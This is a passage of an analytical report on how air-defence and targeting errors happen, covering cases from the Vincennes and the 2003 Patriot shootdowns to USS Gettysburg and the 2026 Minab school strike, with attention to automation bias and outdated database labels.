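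The Ramon case fits poorly with the idea that misses cluster on unusual objects. The military said the drone was similar to others it had intercepted, and Israel National News reports that the air force shot down three more near the Egyptian border at about the same time. A familiar kind of drone can still have an unfamiliar route or a poor radar track, but without details of either, the case supports only the narrower claim that an object that is detected but not labeled hostile may trigger no response.

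The Jerusalem Post (2025) suggests two other explanations, both from outside the inquiry. Sirens had sounded in communities near the Egyptian border shortly after 2 p.m., and the authorities declared that incident over within ten minutes, which may have led the defenders to relax before another drone arrived. Some officials in the south said that air defences there had declined after the war with Iran in June.

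### The balloons that a filter may have hidden

Software can dismiss an object before any operator sees it. In early 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America before a US fighter shot it down on 4 February. A general told Canadian MPs that NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, had followed the balloon for most of its flight over Canada, with some gaps in radar coverage (openparliament.ca, 2023).

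Erickson (2023), in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, introduces a briefing in which NORAD's commander disclosed that four earlier balloons had approached or crossed the United States without anyone detecting them at the time.

VanHerck later described a likely contributor. He told reporters, as quoted by DefenseScoop, that radars filter their data by speed and that operators can set "velocity gates" to remove slow clutter. Such a gate works like a template with a single cue, because it treats slow objects as harmless whatever their size or altitude. A surveillance balloon flies far higher than most birds, but a filter based only on speed ignores that difference. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, told PBS that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever does not fit the threats they expect.

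The filter may have caused the four misses, but this is still an inference. VanHerck discussed the gates to explain why NORAD had suddenly begun to find more objects, and the earlier balloons may also have passed through gaps in coverage. If the filter did remove the balloons, the operators never saw them and so made no error of judgment.

After 4 February, NORAD adjusted its radars to look for small, slow objects at high altitude, which VanHerck said gave "a better categorization of radar tracks" (Task & Purpose, 2023). Fighters then shot down three more objects, on 10, 11 and 12 February. Like the Chinese balloon, these were not transmitting their positions or in contact with air traffic control (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025). President Biden said a few days later that they were most likely private or research balloons. The new settings revealed objects that the old ones might have hidden,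 but someone still had to identify them.

### Other explanations

Sometimes a crew correctly identifies a hostile object, loses track of it, and then fails to recognise it when it reappears. In October 2024 a drone from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, killed four soldiers at an Israeli training base. Berman (2024), in *Hezbollah UAV that killed 4 dropped off radar, then briefly reappeared*, reports that jets and helicopters had already pursued the drone and fired at it twice. When it disappeared from radar, the air force assumed it had crashed. It reappeared for about a minute before the strike, but nobody recognised it as a drone.

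The table compares this case with the others.

| Incident | Did sensors detect the object? | Did anyone judge it harmless? | Other causes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opana | Yes | Yes, as expected bombers | Little training, nobody to ask |
| Tower 22 | Yes, about four minutes before impact | Unclear, possibly as birds | Distraction, fatigue, weak drills |
| Tel Aviv | Yes, for about six minutes | Probably, but accounts differ on the class | Second drone, false blips, broken radar contact |
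| Hezbollah drone | Yes, then contact was lost | The crew assumed it had crashed | Lost track, many low-flying objects |
| Yavne | Yes, with gaps | No, the crew suspected it but could not exclude a civilian aircraft | Broken radar contact |
| Ramon | Yes | It had no hostile label, for unknown reasons | Possibly reduced attention and resources |
| Earlier balloons | Not at the time | A filter may have removed them | Gaps in radar coverage |

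Opana is the only clear case of a person mistaking a detected hostile object for a specific harmless one, and Tel Aviv is a probable one. Poor radar contact contributed to at least two of the other cases and would have made any classification method less reliable, because a broken track gives the operator fewer cues and less time.

Missing procedures and overload explain most of what is known about Tower 22. The night crew worked 12-hour shifts, which the Army later cut to eight. Investigators found that the crew did not feel free to make important decisions because an enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer. The base's higher command had also refused requests for a better drone-detecting radar and a system that could shoot drones down. A better-drilled crew might have ordered everyone to take cover without knowing what the object was.

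These explanations are compatible with template matching. A tired operator with a poor track and no checklist is likely to rely more on the expectation that such contacts are harmless, as they usually are. But the same operator may instead fail to look, and the inquiry reports seldom include enough detail to show which happened.

### Why the record contains so few misses

A false alarm tends to leave evidence, such as a siren that residents hear or the wreck of a friendly aircraft, but a hostile object that passes as harmless and does no damage may leave only an unremarkable track. Several former senior officials denied knowing of any earlier balloon flights, and NORAD's failure to spot the balloons would help explain why (Good Morning America, 2023).

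Lithuania had a similar problem on a smaller scale in September 2026, when a flock of birds caused an air alert lasting about 40 minutes. *Defense minister demands answers after drone incident* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the defence minister then asked why there had been no similar response at about 4 a.m., when radar detected an unidentified object crossing the border. The alert was public immediately, but the earlier contact reached the news through the minister's questions. He also noted that a flock of birds can match a drone's speed and radar reflection.

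Secrecy hides more of the evidence. In December 2025, the State Comptroller of Israel announced in *Audit of Aerial Defense in the Defense Establishment* (2025) only that an audit had taken place and that neither parliament nor the public would receive the report. Armed forces have good reason to hide which objects their operators misread, since an enemy could use the information, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting the errors.

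Interception figures do not show how often hostile drones were taken for harmless ones. Berman reports that 221 of about 1,200 drones fired at Israel by October 2024, or 18%, got through, but does not separate those that went undetected, those that were misclassified and those that the defences tried and failed to stop. Ynet News reports a much higher interception rate for Houthi drones, more than 98% of roughly 150 by September 2025. That leaves about three at most, and the strikes on Tel Aviv, Yavne and Ramon already account for three. If the count were exact, nearly every Houthi drone that got through would not have been labelled hostile. It is probably not exact, because the military had already counted more than 200 Houthi drones and cruise missiles by July 2024, many of which US forces shot down.

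### What hindsight does to the evidence

After the explosion at Tower 22, a leader ran into the operations centre and shouted, "How did you guys not see it?" By then everyone knew which contact had mattered. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Investigators start with that knowledge and can trace one track back from the impact, whereas the operator saw it among birds, noise and other aircraft.

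Suppose an operator had seen 1,000 low, faint blips in nine months and correctly dismissed 999 of them. An inquiry into the one that was a drone would treat its low altitude as an obvious clue, even though the other 999 were also low. The Israeli military seems to have allowed for this after Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post, it said almost anyone could have made the operator's mistake in the circumstances. The US Army's report on Tower 22 was much harsher about the crew, perhaps with good reason, since they had received a warning.

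Hindsight can also make template matching look like a better explanation than it is. Nearly every hostile aircraft shares some cue with a harmless class, so an investigator who looks for a resemblance after a miss will usually find one. The westerly approach to Tel Aviv is evidence of template matching only if operators were less likely to recognise drones from the west than equally visible drones from elsewhere. The air force could test this by showing operators the recording from that night, mixed with recordings of intercepted drones and ordinary traffic, without telling them which is which. For Ramon, it could start with the tracks of the three drones it intercepted at about the same time.

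## When have friendly or civilian aircraft and vehicles been taken for hostile ones?

After a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, investigators can often compare what the system recorded with what the crew believed. On the US cruiser Vincennes in 1988, the crew misread data that were largely correct. When American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two allied jets in 2003, the software had mislabeled the jets. The case of the US cruiser Gettysburg, which fired on two American jets in 2024, falls between these two and is probably closer to that of the Vincennes, though the Navy has blacked out much of the evidence.

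### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. About seven minutes later, the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack, as ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) recounts.

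The ship's Aegis system displayed the aircraft as a track with a speed, an altitude and IFF replies. It did not label the aircraft a fighter, and the crew had to work out what it was. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* summarises the ship's data tapes, which show that the aircraft held a nearly constant course, climbed steadily and sent a civilian code throughout.

From the first minute, the crew's reports differed from the recorded data. Several crew members reported a military IFF reply on a code they associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recorders registered no such reply from the airliner. One likely explanation is that an operator left the IFF query aimed at the airfield after the airliner had departed, and a military aircraft there answered it. The crew also knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, so the reply fitted what they expected.

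The crew warned the aircraft by radio and got no reply, but most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. One officer said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Others reported that it was descending and gaining speed. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. The aircraft was nine miles away when the missiles struck.

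The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares it with the later findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation. In the first account, the aircraft was diving at more than 500 mph outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 mph inside the corridor. Reporting a climbing aircraft as a diving one was the more serious error, because the two speeds are fairly close and either would suit an airliner or a fighter.

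In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) attributed such errors to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. He concluded that, after the report of a military reply, a key operator seemed to have made the evidence fit a scenario he already had in mind. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment".

Scenario fulfilment goes further than the template matching in the Navy experiments. Those participants usually noticed a value that did not fit their template but kept the template anyway. An officer who did the same on Vincennes would have told Rogers that the F-14 was climbing and perhaps offered a reason. Rogers instead heard that it was descending, as an attacker would be expected to.

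Later researchers have suggested a simpler explanation for that report. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and the old number then went to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have read out the other aircraft's altitude. Comparing the altitudes the crew spoke aloud with the recorded altitudes of both aircraft could distinguish the two explanations. If the spoken altitudes match those of the distant aircraft, expectation need not have distorted the report. But a mix-up over track numbers would not explain why the crew gave so little weight to the civilian code, and both problems could have occurred together.

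The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner and is the closest thing to a control. According to Iran Chamber Society, its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before Vincennes fired. The available data could therefore support a correct identification. But Sides was not in the gun battle, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether stress, equipment or expectation led the two crews to different judgments.

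The *Los Angeles Times* article "Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew" reports that investigators acknowledged mistakes on board but put much of the blame on Iran. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings and withdrew the one administrative censure that Fogarty's superiors had reported.

### The Tornado that matched a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The best public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry's findings.

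Patriot's computer compares the flight profile and other properties of each track with stored criteria for different threats, then shows the operators a symbol for the class it assigns. That night the crew were watching for ballistic missiles. A track coming straight towards them appeared with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. They sent an IFF query and received no answer. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

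The Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base and was at 17,938 feet. An anti-radiation missile also descends towards the radar it is attacking, so software that considers only the flight path and the lack of an IFF reply can mistake an aircraft approaching a runway near the radar for a missile. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

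Broad criteria can make most of the software's missile labels wrong, even if few friendly aircraft meet them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war; the other figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one in 200 aircraft had an IFF fault, and that one in 20 of those at some point met the broad criteria while flying towards a Patriot radar. The software would then label about ten friendly aircraft as missiles. If Iraq had fired five real anti-radiation missiles and the software had recognised them all, only a third of the labels would have been correct. With tighter criteria that just one in 400 of the aircraft with IFF faults met, the share would rise to about 91%. Broad criteria might catch an unfamiliar missile that tighter ones would miss, but this justifies the extra false alarms only if Iraq was likely to have such a missile.

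The Board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not count on that, because if the target had been a real missile, waiting too long might have killed them. They also had little independent evidence against the software's label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

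The IFF system failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. An encrypted reply (Mode 4) from the Tornado would have kept it from being classified as a missile, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

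The Tornado was the second of a pair. The summary does not describe the first aircraft's encounter with the battery. If that aircraft flew much the same approach with a working IFF, its survival would suggest that the flight profile alone was not enough to trigger the engagement.

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, which made an independent check less likely. The crews had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to the particular threats from Iraq or to spotting false alarms. The software was therefore set up, and the crew trained, to recognise a broad class of missile that was poorly suited to this war. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a person and a machine sharing a template, but the crew may have accepted the symbol without comparing the track with anything in memory.

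The Register (2004) described the crew as inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology. The British summary says they were fully trained but criticizes what the training covered. More of the same training might have made them faster but no better at questioning whether a missile symbol was correct.

American and British investigators weighed the causes differently. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board also cited the transponder, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's isolation and the planning of air routes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

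The British account is more convincing. Transponders fail, and the procedures for an aircraft with a failed transponder worked only if its crew knew about the fault. A system that shoots at aircraft near their own airfield has to allow for aircraft whose transponders have failed.

### The Navy jet and a missile that may not have existed

Less than two weeks after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The Register reports that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly. Patriot's software had displayed an incoming ballistic missile.

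Short accounts usually say that the software mistook the F/A-18 for that missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, gives a different account in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He says the missile on the screen was probably a false track caused by interference between radars. After the Tornado incident, the crews had kept their launchers on standby to avoid another mistake. When the track appeared, a battalion officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the interceptors hit White's aircraft, which was in their path.

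If this is right, the software classified an object that did not exist, and the interceptors then locked on to the jet. The software never matched the jet to the wrong template. The operators needed to know whether another radar could detect the missile and whether readying the launchers would also fire them. Better knowledge of how an F/A-18 differs from a ballistic missile would not have helped them. They had minutes at most, because a short-range ballistic missile arrives soon after launch.

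This case still belongs with the Tornado case because the software classified the target as hostile in both. The battery crew that fired on the Tornado accepted that label and chose to fire, while the people supervising the second battery apparently did not intend to fire when they did.

### USS Gettysburg

At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024, early the next morning in the Red Sea, USS Gettysburg launched a missile at an American F/A-18 Super Hornet that was preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The two aviators ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later the ship fired at a second Super Hornet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Gettysburg's crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, who had been attacking ships in the area for months.

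The ship's screens should have identified the jets as friendly through either IFF or Link 16, a data network over which aircraft report their own position and identity. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets appeared as "unknown", which was correct given that the system lacked the data to call them friendly.

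Several problems then made an unknown contact look more dangerous. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and had restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead also had a faulty radar. According to The Washington Times (2025), a shift change had brought in operators who did not know about the IFF fault. These operators presumably gave a missing IFF reply more weight than it deserved.

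The crew also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. With that false base rate, an operator could read every cue correctly and still mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

The evidence against the missile label was substantial. The Washington Times quotes the investigation as finding "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, but the public version does not list them all. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which he wrote before the Navy released its findings:

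- One operator had received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before the helicopter landed.
- Another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer.
- Someone on the carrier had said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly.

Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings. His account agrees with those findings on the IFF and Link 16 faults and on people's failure to speak up forcefully. If he is right about the radar emissions, the ship's computers held some of the evidence that could have corrected the mistake, but the captain could not see it.

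Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded personnel across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The published accounts do not give the time the crew had between deciding that the first jet was a missile and firing. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the watch officer for the carrier group did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The second missile was in the air within a minute or so of the first, so there was little chance to stop it, but a third shot was still possible.

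### Which pattern fits Gettysburg?

The crew appears to have changed the first jet's classification from "unknown" to "anti-ship cruise missile", just as people supplied the hostile class on Vincennes. Eyer writes that when the radar picked up the jet again after the helicopter landed, the crew mistakenly identified it as a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming hostile missile, and he refers to the operator responsible. The official accounts also describe misidentification by the crew.

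The Gettysburg incident only partly resembles the Vincennes one. Vincennes's system showed a civilian code and a climbing aircraft, while Gettysburg's failed to identify the jets. This software fault contributed to the error, but people then mislabelled the jets. According to The War Zone, a Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected ships other than cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

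This conclusion could change, because the Navy has heavily redacted the report. Aegis can assign some identities automatically under rules that a crew sets in advance. If the full version shows that such a rule labelled the jets as missiles, the case would more closely resemble the Tornado's.

Investigators put most of the blame on people. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The system never labeled the jets hostile, but the operators could have relied too much on the missing friendly label by assuming that a working system would have shown one, which is the omission form of automation bias.

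The jets' direction of flight may also have contributed. A Super Hornet returning to its carrier flies towards the ships that Gettysburg was defending, as a missile would, and the Tornado was likewise descending towards a base near the battery. An approaching course is a poor sign of hostility when friendly aircraft land at the place under attack. Speed should have helped more, because a jet in the last stage of a carrier landing flies far more slowly than most anti-ship cruise missiles. The public accounts do not give the speeds shown on the ship's screens.

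### A wrong identification with hours to check

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military personnel had followed the car for about eight hours, believing its driver worked for the local branch of Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces were expecting another attack.

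Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. The watchers saw Ahmadi visit a building they considered suspicious and load containers into the car. They took the containers, which almost certainly held water, for explosives. Each new observation was consistent with the attack they expected, though most could also have been part of an ordinary working day.

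Nothing in the public findings suggests that software had labelled the car. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports an existing belief) and poor communication. He found no violation of the law. He also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer under those conditions could easily have missed the child.

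In Kabul, people made this kind of mistake without an automated label or a one-minute deadline. More time would have helped only if the watchers had used it to look for evidence against their theory. Watching for longer could even make such a theory seem stronger, because an innocent driver keeps doing things that a bomber might also do. Those making the final decision still believed it was urgent, so they did not have all eight hours for calm reflection.

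The table puts the five cases side by side.

| Case | What the system showed | Who or what supplied the hostile class | Where the contrary evidence was | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing track with a civilian code | The crew | In the ship's own data | About 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain |
| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | Software | Mostly outside the battery | About 1 minute |
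| Navy F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | Software | Possibly on other radars | Minutes at most |
| Gettysburg | Unknown contacts | Probably the crew | On the ship and with other units | Enough, investigators concluded |
| Kabul | Video with no known software label | People watching the video | Partly in the video | About 8 hours |

### How much do faults, poor training and fatigue explain?

IFF failures look like the strongest alternative explanation to template matching. The British Board concluded that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the Tornado from being classified as a missile, and a reliable IFF display would probably have saved the Super Hornet. But the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz was shot down even though its transponder was working and sending a civilian code.

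Even where IFF failed, the failure explains only part of the error, because a missing reply makes an aircraft unknown, not hostile. Patriot's computer classified the unknown Tornado as a missile because it met the computer's criteria for one. Gettysburg's crew probably made the same mistake because they expected another attack after hours of drone and missile attacks. In both cases, a loose resemblance to a missile seems to have served as the "positive hostile" identification, which should come from separate evidence.

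Poor communications had a similar effect. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, and the Board considered it likely that a better one would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. On Gettysburg, some of the necessary information was available on the ship or over the radio but did not reach the captain in a form he acted on. A better network would have helped the Patriot crew more than it would have helped people who had already identified the aircraft correctly but did not press the point.

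Lack of joint training probably explains the failure to correct the mistake on Gettysburg better than it explains the mistake itself. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little integrated training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. A crew that had practised more often with the carrier's aircraft might have known when the last jets were due, but the two jets would still have appeared as unknown.

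The evidence for fatigue is the weakest. Business Insider, which reviewed the Gettysburg investigation, reports only that tiredness may have played a role. Task & Purpose mentions "physiological and psychological factors" without giving hours of sleep or time on watch. Tired people make more mistakes, but tiredness alone would not explain why three jets in succession all looked like cruise missiles, whereas a shared fault in the IFF or a shared expectation would.

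Blame cannot be divided among these causes by percentage. The Tornado would probably have survived if its transponder had worked, if the criteria had been tighter, or if the crew had waited. Because each change alone might have been enough, the shares would add up to well over 100%. Investigators are also likely to emphasise what their own organisation can change or what another organisation did wrong, which may partly explain why the American and British findings on the Tornado differ.

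Early accounts are even less reliable about who made the identification. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes US Central Command as blaming Kuwaiti air defences. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, says operators mistook the jets for Iranian threats on a cluttered radar picture. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, instead says a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles. A pilot and a ground crew would have had different displays and cues, so the cause of the mistake remains unclear.

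### What the accidents leave uncounted

Investigators choose these cases because they ended badly. We can learn from them how a crew misidentified a target, but not how often the same method works. An Aegis crew that correctly identifies a hundred airliners from a few familiar cues produces no accident report. A crew that nearly fires on a friendly aircraft and then reconsiders doesn't produce one either, unless somebody records the near miss.

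Patriot's record in 2003 is a partial exception because we know the number of engagements. Of the 11, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the long-run rate of friendly hits under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. One of the ten targets that the software labelled as ballistic missiles was a friendly aircraft, and so was the only target it labelled as an anti-radiation missile. One case is too few to estimate an error rate for the anti-radiation label, and the nine successes against ballistic missiles don't show how well the software recognised anti-radiation missiles.

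The choice of denominator matters just as much. Two losses in about 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000, compared with 18% of launches. The first figure is closer to a pilot's risk on each mission, and the second to the risk that a Patriot launch is aimed at a friendly aircraft. Neither figure is enough to judge how far a supervisor should trust a missile symbol on the screen, because we would also need to know how many friendly aircraft the software labelled as missiles, including those that the crews recognised in time.

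Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged it. Nobody was hurt. The battery had not fired, so the incident is not among the 11 engagements, although each side mistook the other for an enemy.

In the Red Sea campaign, too, a count of aircraft lost would leave out some failures to recognise a friend. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the end of 2024, and more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, so the loss of one friendly jet to a ship's missile is a rare event. That count excludes the third jet that Gettysburg targeted. It also excludes a mistake by a German warship in February 2024. Business Insider reports that the ship targeted an American drone and failed to destroy it only because of a technical malfunction.

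## What do AI-assisted strikes show about wrong labels?

Most of the crews who misidentified aircraft had only minutes to judge a moving object, but a wrong label can also stay in a database for years. Armed forces prepare for war by listing fixed sites such as bases and command posts, with the coordinates and a description of each. If war starts, planners choose targets from the list, and an error in one entry reaches everyone who uses the list.

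The best-documented case is the American missile strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps planners choose and rank targets. The system is part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and also trains software to recognise objects in drone video. The recognition software may have played no part in the Minab strike.

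### How an old label shapes a new look

A database label differs from a template in that it assigns one particular place to a class rather than describing the class. But a reviewer who reads "naval base" beside a set of coordinates will expect what naval bases usually have, and a school's walls, gates and football pitch could also belong to a base. The Navy operators in the threat-assessment studies similarly fitted odd values into the template they already had.

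Trusting the label is reasonable if somebody checked it recently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3% of the military sites on a list change to another use each year, and that play markings on the ground are 20 times as likely at a site that has changed as at one that hasn't. A reviewer sees such markings in a new image.

| Last check of the label | Chance the site is military before seeing the image | After seeing play markings |
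|---|---|---|
| 1 year ago | 97% | 62% |
| 10 years ago | 74% | 12% |

A reviewer who treats a ten-year-old label as current can read the image correctly and still conclude that the site is probably military. Even a 62% probability that it is military would be a reason to investigate further before firing.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds the date Amnesty International gives for the wall that separated the school from the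 base.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Before the wall | The building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) |
| 2013–2016 | A wall appeared between the building and the base |
| By 2017 | Builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances |
| 2018 | A satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst noticed changes and recorded them |
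| February 2026 | The target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility |

The analyst wrote the 2019 note in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, MIDB. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

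The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, entrances and play markings were already there, and its age alone would not explain the mistake. The reviewers either did not look closely at the building or saw these features and took them for part of a base. A person could notice the changes at the time, as the analyst who wrote the note did.

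Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target in the usual sequence before the strike. The New Indian Express, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If every reviewer relied on the same database entry, each approval added little evidence that the entry was correct, though it may have made the next reviewer more confident.

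Target vetting, an optional procedure, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it before the strike. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. This review had become routine but was not mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have exposed the error. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up this kind of work.

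### People, old data or AI?

In an early report for Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. He reported in March that the site was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Reviewers who checked targets in the last day or two would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared current images with older ones.

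The officials who described the inquiry in September put more weight on how the command used software. The White House wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes. Some staff also expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

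These accounts conflict less than the headline "Humans — not AI" suggests. Both trace the wrong label to people and old records, and neither claims that software misidentified a school as a base. They differ on why nobody corrected the label. If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it, they showed the omission form of automation bias, even though Maven never gave them a wrong answer of its own. The September account is stronger on this point because its sources worked on the inquiry, whereas some of Albergotti's described how such reviews normally work. But the September sources are also anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their statements against the report.

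Maven's use in the Minab strike is, by itself, weak evidence that Maven contributed to the mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so nearly every mistaken strike would have involved Maven whether or not it made mistakes more likely. Testing whether it did would require comparing Maven-supported strikes with strikes that planners prepared without it under the same time pressure, and there were few of those in the campaign.

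The software may still have influenced which targets planners put first. Officials said the Minab site went into Maven with its old label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside the system. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents, while Military Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications. A high rank may be sensible for a site labelled as an IRGC naval facility, but ranking does not test whether the label is true. A busy reviewer could easily take a high rank as a sign that somebody had checked.

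The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian school by late October 2026. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that "we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said the report had been all but complete for months. On 20 October, in an exchange posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), Hegseth said there was "still an investigation ongoing" and that the Pentagon would release it "when it's time".

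United Nations investigators have already found that the United States did not do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The White House rejected their report.

### Would software have recognised the school?

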